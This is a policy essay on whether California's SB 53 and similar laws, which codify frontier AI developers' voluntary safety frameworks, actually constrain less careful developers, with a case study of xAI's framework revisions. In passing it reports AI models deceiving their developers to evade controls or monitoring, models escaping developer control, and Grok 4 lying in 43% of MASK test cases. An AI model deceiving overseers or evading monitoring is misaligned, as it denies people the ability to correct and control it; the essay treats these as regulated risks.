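# Do laws that copy the leading AI developers' safety practices constrain the less careful ones?

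## The argument, and how to tell whether a rule constrains anyone

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Starting in 2023, some of them voluntarily published plans for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its developer can no longer control. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made parts of this practice mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework (a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks), and to publish a transparency report on the risks and tests of each new model.

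Legislators took much of the content of these laws from the companies the laws regulate. Such rules will place little burden on careful developers. They may force less careful ones to catch up, or they may have almost no effect if every developer they cover already complies or can comply by posting a document online.

Supporters have been open about the copying. In finding (l) of SB 53, the California legislature declared that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The office of State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, made the same case in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, writing that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

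Anthropic (2025), one of the regulated companies, agreed. It endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and gave two reasons. First, the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow"; it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as the others. Second, without the bill, developers of ever more powerful models could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure work in order to compete. Taken alone, the first reason implies that the law changes nothing at Anthropic, but the second implies that it might later. An endorsement from a company that already complies is weak evidence that a law works, since the company gives up little and its less careful rivals may have to give up more. *What is California's AI safety law?*, a Brookings commentary from outside the industry, reaches a similar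 view, with the qualification that the law mostly codifies what major companies "already claim to follow".

### What developers did before the laws

The first safety framework was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, according to the version history in METR's *Published company policies*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had proposed such policies earlier that year. Most frameworks use if-then rules. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises safeguards once a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025, for example, was the ability to significantly help someone with at most an undergraduate technical degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed this threshold needed stronger security and stronger barriers against misuse.

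Not every framework has all the parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them and found safeguards for released models in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing in seven. That last commitment matters because a test that understates a model's abilities can miss that the model has reached a threshold.

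Alongside the frameworks, developers published system cards or model cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, limitations and test results. SB 53 now requires roughly the same document, which it calls a transparency report. Even the companies with the best reputations were never fully reliable about publishing these cards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that in the spring of 2025, Google DeepMind left its flagship model without a safety report for weeks, and that the first version had little detail.

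AI developers came closest to a common promise on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by sixteen companies, at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) committed the companies to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, to explain how they would keep below it, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. They could change their approach as the science developed, as long as they told the public and gave reasons. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them and did not name anyone to judge compliance.

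More companies joined by February 2025, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records, which brought the total to twenty. The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows what they delivered:

| Delivered by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
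| A related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Neither | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

That record is better than might be expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, but the other nine companies produced theirs afterwards with no legal duty to do so. METR counted twelve published frameworks in its March 2025 edition, a month after the deadline, and still twelve in its December edition. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). Two large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed.

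So the voluntary system brought in most of the developers that had promised something, but it had no means of dealing with the rest and could not bind the leaders either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, credits the leading developers with more safety work than any law required. But these companies write the commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise all of it when they see fit, and no institution can make them delay or withdraw a model.

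### Three claims that sound like one

The phrase "level playing field" covers more than one idea. "Leader" and "laggard" are also imprecise, because a developer can be ahead on one practice and behind on another. Google DeepMind, for example, had a detailed framework but was late with a safety report. People who argue about these laws make three separate claims.

One argument, made in finding (l), is that some developers do less than the common level and a legal duty will bring them up to it. Evidence for or against this has to come from what those developers did before and after the law.

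Another is that the law stops the leaders from backsliding, which means weakening a practice or commitment they had already adopted. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* made this argument for a federal law, under which disclosures that are now voluntary "could not be withdrawn in the future". When SB 53 came into force, Anthropic repeated that companies could no longer quietly abandon such commitments. The Future of Life Institute reported that, by July 2026, such backsliding had occurred at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a danger line.

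The third claim, usually made by critics, is lock-in, meaning that the law fixes practice at today's level by discouraging or forbidding anything stricter or better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but also that waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI bill, uses the history of the internet to show that policymakers' early choices can set a path that is hard to leave. It concludes that these choices deserve care and that lawmakers should build in ways to adjust thresholds later. Anthropic answers the lock-in claim by arguing that a transparency law can standardise good practices "without setting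 them in stone", because it leaves the technical content open.

Any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, a law might make one careless developer improve its practices but let every leading developer weaken theirs. The claims about backsliding and lock-in can also conflict, because not every revision is clearly better or worse. If a developer drops a promise to pause and adds a promise of regular outside review, a rule strict enough to stop the first change may also stop the second.

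### When a floor binds

A floor is the least that a law lets any covered developer do. It binds a developer that would do less without it, and it is slack for every other developer. Suppose that safety practice fits on a scale from 0 to 10, that three firms stand at 8, 7 and 3, and that a law sets the floor at 6. Only the third firm has to move today. If *F* is the floor and *p* is the level a firm would choose with no law, then a law that firms obey raises practice by

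max(0, *F* − *p*)

which gives three points for the third firm and nothing for the other two. On this first look a critic could fairly say that the law does nothing to two firms out of three.

If competition became so harsh that the first firm wanted to drop from 8 to 4, the law would stop it at 6. The law would then constrain a firm it did not constrain before, keeping it two points higher than it would otherwise be. But an outside observer would see a fall from 8 to 6 and might well conclude that the law had failed. It would be just as easy to credit the law with a rise it did not cause. If the third firm's customers were about to insist on a 6 anyway, the firm would have risen from 3 to 6 without the law.

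The floor lets the first firm drop to 6, two points below where it started, so a common floor can't hold leaders "in place." SB 53 goes somewhat further, since each developer must also follow its own published framework, though it may amend that framework. Lock-in would mean that the first firm, which was on its way to 9, stayed at 8 because the law made the next step costly or illegal. A minimum does not do that by itself, but lock-in could still happen if lawyers or managers came to treat the minimum as all that anyone can expect.

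The three levels also depend on one another. The first firm may want to drop to 4 because it is losing business to the third firm, which is at 3. If so, raising the third firm to 6 removes part of the temptation, and the law protects the leader's practice without ever binding the leader. This seems to me the most interesting version of the level-playing-field argument.

The argument also has some support in the developers' own documents. In 2025 Anthropic reserved the right in its policy to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and Google DeepMind and Meta judged a model's danger partly by what other available models already made possible.

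### Four tests for a real case

We don't have such numbers for real developers, and nobody can observe *p*, but we can ask four questions about each case: what the law requires, whether the developer would have done it anyway, whether the developer changed its conduct or only its documents, and whether anyone would notice and punish a breach.

A law often requires less than its summary suggests. Procedural requirements oblige a developer to have a plan, publish it and follow it, while substantive requirements set what the plan must achieve, such as a maximum level of risk. Anthropic praised SB 53 because it relies on disclosure and avoids the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. In the numerical example, the firm at 3 could comply fully with a purely procedural law by publishing an honest plan to stay at 3 and following it.

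It is hardest to establish whether the developer would have done the same without the law, and dates alone can mislead. Twelve companies, including xAI and Meta, had published a framework by March 2025, half a year before Newsom signed SB 53. The law therefore does not explain why those documents exist, though it may have changed their content. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This timing suggests that the deadlines had an effect, but they were so close together that it is difficult to say which mattered. A company may also start to comply while a bill is still being debated, so part of a law's effect can come before it is passed.

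A developer can respond to a disclosure law by writing better documents without changing its practices. Stronger evidence of change would be a test it had not run before, a safeguard it added, or a release it held back. Outsiders rarely see these things, and a company's signature on a set of commitments is weak evidence of them. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, yet it received the lowest grade of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and its panel grades by judgement, but Mistral's lack of a safety framework is a fact. Better documents are still useful when the law aims at disclosure, because outsiders can check what a company does against what it promised.

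METR listed the six companies that delivered nothing under the Seoul commitments, but they faced no formal penalty. A law changes this only if breaches are likely to be discovered and have consequences when they are. A company that considers only money will compare the cost of compliance with the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and its fuller duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity may well matter more. Some breaches are also harder to detect than others. Any reader can see that a report is missing, but the staff involved may be the only people who know that a test was skipped or done carelessly.

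### How far apart the developers stood

The levels 8, 7 and 3 are invented. The most detailed source on the real gap is a study by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Its researchers scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion received a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored each part, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

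Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a peer ceiling, the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best commitment any developer makes on each point. The peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

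| Part of the framework | Best single score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them with safeguards | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

These figures partly back up the supporters' case, because a typical developer could improve a lot by adopting existing practices. Governance has the widest gap, and much of what is missing there (risk officers, board committees, internal audit) has a long history in banking and other industries, so a law could spread it. Copying can do less for the analysis of risk, where even the imaginary best framework scores only 39%. No developer got above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk that it had not already thought of, so a law that copies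 existing practice would have almost nothing to copy there.

There is also no single leader to imitate. Anthropic's score is 20 points below the ceiling, and on 16 of the 65 criteria the highest score went to a company outside the five best-known developers. Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on modelling how a risk could turn into harm, but its 15% for governance was below the median.

The study scores written commitments, which greatly limits what it can show about how laws affect behaviour. A careful company with a terse framework would score worse than one that promises much and delivers little. The criteria also record only whether the document includes a process, not whether the process is any good. Broader assessments rank some companies differently. The Future of Life Institute, which also considers research, testing and incidents, places Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta,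 whereas SaferAI puts Meta ahead by a point.

The scores also cover some documents that developers have since replaced. SaferAI scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by METR's latest listing. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and SaferAI scored the revised versions, which were Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and xAI's version of August 2025. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1, and Meta published a new framework in April 2026. The scores therefore roughly describe developers' frameworks when SB 53 became law. That makes them a useful starting point for a comparison, although some companies wrote those versions when the bill was already before the legislature. The scores exclude the separate compliance framework that Anthropic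 published in December 2025 to meet its legal duties, because SaferAI considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

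## California's SB 53: what it copies and what it leaves to each company

SB 53 lists the subjects that a safety framework has to cover, and each company decides what to write about them. The law sets no minimum score of the kind SaferAI calculated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), dated eighteen days before Newsom signed the bill, told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Developers would only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

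The law defines those risks narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
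- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A model that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid would probably fall outside this definition, because a person is directing the attack. An earlier version of the bill, described in the same committee's *SB 53* analysis of 16 July 2025, covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack.

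### The framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework. The duty to comply matters most, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework is liable to a civil penalty. The July version of the bill required developers to write, implement and publish their plan. Legislators added the duty to comply later, in the same summer that they softened much of the rest of the bill.

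The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, which AGORA reproduces in full:

| Subject | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| Using national and international standards and industry best practice | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where the thresholds lie and how to test for them |
| Safeguards that follow from those tests | Which safeguards to apply and how strong to make them |
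| Review before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Who reviews, and what would stop a release |
| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | How much outsiders do, and who they are |
| Updating the framework | What triggers an update, beyond a yearly review |
| Security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | How strong a thief to guard against |
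| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How closely to watch for them |
| Internal governance | Who is responsible for carrying out the plan |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | How to assess these risks and what to do about them |

These requirements are procedural. For example, the statute requires only that a developer describe its approach to using third parties, so a company that rarely uses any could say so and comply. The Brookings commentary overstates this requirement when it says that frameworks must "include independent assessments".

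Most of the list was familiar to the companies that already had frameworks. Even capability thresholds, which METR did not find in every framework, were new to at most three of those companies.

A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the statute sets no standard for judging the justification. It is also unclear which version binds a company that acts on a new framework before publishing it within the 30 days. The Attorney General could argue that the old published version still applied, and the company could reply that the law gave it 30 days. The law copies a promise that signatories of the Seoul commitments had already made, to explain such changes in public, and adds a deadline and a penalty.

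### Reports on models and incidents

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only list a website, a contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, how far outside evaluators took part and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

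The deadline is stricter than the leading developers' practice. If the model were covered, a delay like Google DeepMind's in the spring of 2025 would now break the law, and anyone who looked for the report on release day could notice that it was missing. So the deadline may well constrain a company that is usually among the leaders.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But few events qualify. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a frontier model, the developer would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state until serious harm followed. However,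 a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The ban on false statements is broader. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to the documents that the law requires, so a blog post or an interview could breach it too. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but that exemption doesn't protect a company that claims a safeguard it knows it lacks.

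Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They initially decide which redactions are necessary. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Senate Bill 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, but under the five-year rule the full text should still exist if a case reaches court.

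Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, but the statute does not define what counts as one violation. Business groups called this cap excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked, unsuccessfully, for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

### Where the law went beyond the leaders

AI companies use new models internally, sometimes before the public hears of them. A transparency report comes too late to prevent any harm done in that period. The Assembly committee warned that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

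An earlier version of the bill went well beyond industry practice here. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer compared three state bills in *The State of State AI Law*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They wrote that SB 53 would force companies to carry out and publish risk assessments for models they used internally, "something no major developer currently does". Each company would have set its own schedule for the assessments and posted them on its website.

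The legislature removed the publication requirement before passing the bill. Under the enacted law, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must issue an annual anonymised report on safety incidents, but the report does not have to cover the summaries. SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment.

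The word "any" creates a further gap, since a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Each company's framework must describe how it approaches assessing these risks, so a company that promised regular assessments would break the law by stopping them. But a company could send very little without breaking the law if its framework made few promises.

Even so, the final version required more than the leaders then did in public, because a state office now receives information that no major developer published. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected that quarterly reporting was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the material. Their objection suggests that they expected the duty to burden their members, which makes it better evidence of a binding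 rule than Anthropic's endorsement. But outsiders cannot check the quality of the summaries.

Legislators made other cuts that summer, as the committee's two analyses show:

| | Drafts of summer 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Tests and safeguards "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Risks from internal use | Assessments on the company's website | Confidential summaries for the state |
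| Outside evaluators | Their independence, their access and any limits on them | The extent of their involvement |
| Release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Public reasons for the decision | No equivalent |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | A report in every case | A report only after death or injury |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

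SB 1047 had gone further than any of these drafts. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee the rules. If a model caused death, injury or certain other harms, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's cap.

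*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, describes the same pattern across the states, where the strictest proposals for frontier models failed and more moderate ones became law. This helps explain why SB 53 resembles existing practice. The leading companies resist a bill less when it requires little of them, but for the same reason it will rarely force them to change what they do when it takes effect.

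### A company that finds a risk and leaves it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objected to this approach in November 2025. ARI argued that if a company discovers that a model already in public use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 contains "no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". The law also does not stop a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant.

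The statute largely supports this. The legislature observed in its opening findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative section makes this a duty. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did contain a substantive requirement, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass death or very large economic damage. By the summer of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier AI laws, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* found "no law on the books" under which a developer's safety practices must adequately address the risks.

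ARI overstates the point a little. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the Attorney General could argue that a document containing no protocols is not a framework, though a very thin plan would probably pass. More importantly, a company that promises in its framework to apply a particular safeguard once a model crosses a threshold must then apply it. The law can therefore oblige a company to reduce a risk it has found, but only if the company has committed to do so in its own framework. ARI accepts that the law holds developers "legally accountable to their own commitments".

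Supporters see that accountability as the main achievement. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, because they might be out of date within a year. It is a weaker argument against a general duty, such as a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because courts or regulators would apply that duty to whatever was known at the time. But experts disagree about how to measure these risks, so under a general duty a careful company might not know in advance whether it could lawfully release a model.

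ARI also points out that SB 53 has no systematic check on whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The audits that legislators deleted would have provided such a check.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them every month on any investigation. But legislators removed contractors from these protections, so the law does not protect an outside tester who reports that a company cancelled a test, even though that tester may be the person who knows most about it.

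### Two firms that skip the same test

Suppose two large developers publish frameworks. Firm A promises outside testing before every release, and Firm B promises to "consider" it. Both fall behind schedule and release frontier models that no outsider has tested.

Neither A's model nor B's has had an outside test, and B's may be the more dangerous. Yet only A has clearly broken the law, because it failed to comply with its own framework, and it could owe a penalty of up to $1 million. B would be in breach if it never considered an outside test, but the minutes of one short meeting might be enough to show that it did.

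Each transparency report must cover the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so both firms have to disclose that none did. A firm that claims otherwise risks breaching the ban on false statements. The disclosure embarrasses both firms, but for A it is also an admission that it broke the law, and the Attorney General needs little more than A's two published documents to make the case.

This gives a company a reason to promise less. Let *q* be the chance that a company will break a promise at any given release, *d* the chance that the Attorney General then sues and wins, and *f* the penalty. The expected cost of the promise per release is

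*q* × *d* × *f*

If A expects to skip the test once in ten releases and to lose half the resulting court cases, the expected fine is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $50,000 per release. That is less than 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the fine alone is hardly a reason to rewrite a framework. If A also expects a lost case to do $100 million of damage to its reputation, the expected cost rises to about $5 million per release, and its lawyers may well suggest promising only to "consider" the test.

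A company that is certain to keep a promise risks no penalty by making it, so SB 53 mainly discourages promises that companies doubt they can keep. Losing some of these does little harm, because readers would have been wrong to rely on them. Others are ambitious promises that a company would have kept nine times out of ten, leading to nine outside tests that B might otherwise never have run.

Legal enforcement also gives A a reason to make definite promises. A promise that the state can enforce is more believable than a voluntary one, so customers, employees and critics have more reason to give A credit for it. Researchers who rate frameworks, such as those at SaferAI, already reward definite wording. Whether this credit outweighs the legal risk depends on how many people read frameworks closely enough to notice the difference between "will" and "will consider".

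A can also avoid breaking its promise by changing "will" to "will consider" before the release, then publishing the new version with a justification within the 30 days. In practice, the law then punishes A only if it skips the test without first changing the rule. The publication requirement is still worth something, because the public learns that A has lowered its standard and can ask why. A could also keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy outside the legal document, as Anthropic can with its two separate documents, but the ban on false statements would still apply to what A said about that policy.

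A substantive requirement would remove B's advantage. If the law required outside testing before every release, both firms would have broken it, and neither would gain from vaguer wording. The risk is that companies would keep paying for a form of outside testing that had stopped finding problems, because the law required it.

### How much detail, and who decides

Lawmakers could also require more specific wording without setting a level of safety. B would then have to explain when it uses outside testers, who decides and on what grounds, and a breach would be much easier to identify. The July draft came close to this by requiring "specific detail". The business groups that opposed the quarterly summaries welcomed the later change to the level of detail required.

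No agency has clear authority to restore that demand. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations that let developers comply with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of which models and companies the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change such definitions directly. Under the final law, only the legislature can change them or add to the list of ten subjects.

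The Carnegie Endowment returned to the question in November 2026 with *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put the law into practice. The title describes the theory behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The study lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among California's early choices that will shape how it manages risks "for years to come".

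On this view, the word "approaches" leaves open how much a company has to write, and the first few years of practice might settle it. If the Attorney General accepts vague frameworks at first, companies will have a fair complaint when a successor demands more. Habit could then make vague frameworks hard to change, even though nothing in the statute requires them to be vague.

Detail also matters because the law is supposed to produce evidence for later policy. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Brookings asks whether transparency reports will contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate". If a company's framework promises only to consider outside testing, legislators will learn little from it about whether such testing works.

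*Trust but Verify* has several contributors who are close to its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the group that first proposed the approach behind SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services. They know the law well but have some stake in its success. Still, the paper does not present SB 53 as sufficient. As enacted, the law relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The paper calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

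California's government has begun to reach a similar conclusion. According to ARI, Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". In August 2026 OpenAI called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Newsom also signed two laws that help prepare for outside checks. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

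On 18 November 2026 the governor's office published recommendations that go further than SB 53 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

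These are recommendations, and the duties in SB 53 are still procedural. But the recommendations count against the strongest form of the lock-in claim. Newsom vetoed a bill with substantive requirements in 2024 and signed a procedural one in 2025, then recommended substantive requirements less than fourteen months later.

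## xAI before and after the law

If SB 53 raises careless developers to the common standard, the effect should be visible at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, which makes the Grok models. Supporters of the bill cited xAI as a developer the law would reach, and Grok 4 gave them a recent example. xAI released the model, its most capable at the time, in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that rival companies had been criticized for publishing such reports late, whereas xAI appeared to have skipped the report. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

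xAI was not behind on everything. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study, gave xAI only 16% for governance as a whole, below the median of 20%, but 75% for protecting staff who report problems. It also got 75% for committing to tell the public about the risks it assesses, level with OpenAI and Anthropic. But it got 10% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model, and 0% for reporting risks to senior management.

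### Two frameworks before the law

xAI's first framework, a draft from February 2025, committed the company to little in the short term (xAI, 2025). It applied only to "future models not currently in development", and its thresholds were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". But xAI did make some firm promises: that it "will" have outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test Grok's safeguards, that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe, and that it would consider its safeguards adequate "only if" Grok's test scores stayed within the thresholds. xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months, but took six.

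In the version of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) extended the framework to its current models and set two real limits. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. xAI later reported that Grok 4, which it had released shortly before setting these limits, lied in 43% of cases, so it already met the second limit. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* raised the more basic objection that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning models that pursue dangerous goals of their own.

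xAI weakened other promises in the same revision. Stelling and colleagues found that the commitment to outside testing of safeguards had gone. What remained was a statement that xAI "may" show outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. "Would immediately notify" became "may notify", and the steps for cutting off dangerous users or shutting down a system also went from "would" to "may". The study lowered several of xAI's scores for these changes, and its researchers complained that xAI had given no reasons for them.

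xAI introduced usable numbers and weaker verbs at the same time, four months before SB 53 took effect. The bill was already before the legislature, and a company that expected the law to hold it to its own framework would have had a motive to write "may", but nothing public shows that this was xAI's reason.

### What xAI added for California

On 30 December 2025, two days before the California act took effect, xAI published a renamed framework in which it declared that it "complies with" the act (xAI, 2025). Most of the text is from the August version. The description of one biology test includes a footnote and a page number from the August document in the middle of a sentence, evidently pasted there by accident.

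Six months later xAI published a much heavier revision of its framework, effective 30 June 2026. It adopts the vocabulary of the European Union's code of practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, and does not mention SB 53 (xAI 2026). The table compares the three versions on the statute's ten subjects.

| Subject in SB 53 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | None named | "References" NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and Frontier Model Forum practices | NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, with terms from the EU code |
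| Capability thresholds | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; under 1 in 2 lies on MASK | Same | No figures |
| Safeguards | Safety training, system prompts, filters | Same | Same, "as appropriate" |
| Review before release | "Will also balance various factors" | Adds a review of test results and safeguards | Evaluations are "a precondition for release" |
| Third parties | "May" give red teams unredacted documents | Same | No passage on outside assessment of catastrophic risk |
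| Updates | "Continuously review and adjust" | Adds updates before major new capabilities and after incidents | "Will review this Framework periodically" |
| Security of model weights | Enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" | Adds encryption, access controls and monitoring | A security goal that also covers state-sponsored attackers |
| Incidents | "May notify" police; "may" shut a system down | Adds ways of spotting incidents | "Will" investigate and file reports the law requires; "may" shut down |
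| Governance | Named risk owners | Risk owners also carry out "periodic audits" | Risk owners, plus "legal and compliance reviews" |
| Internal use | "May" publish the share of its code that AI writes | "We review catastrophic risks" before extensive rollout | Only a general rule covering any "use" of a model |

The December additions are the best evidence that SB 53 changed anything at xAI. They cover items on the statute's list that were missing from the August text, and they appeared within days of the deadline. xAI also replaced its definition of a catastrophe, which was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, with the statute's, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

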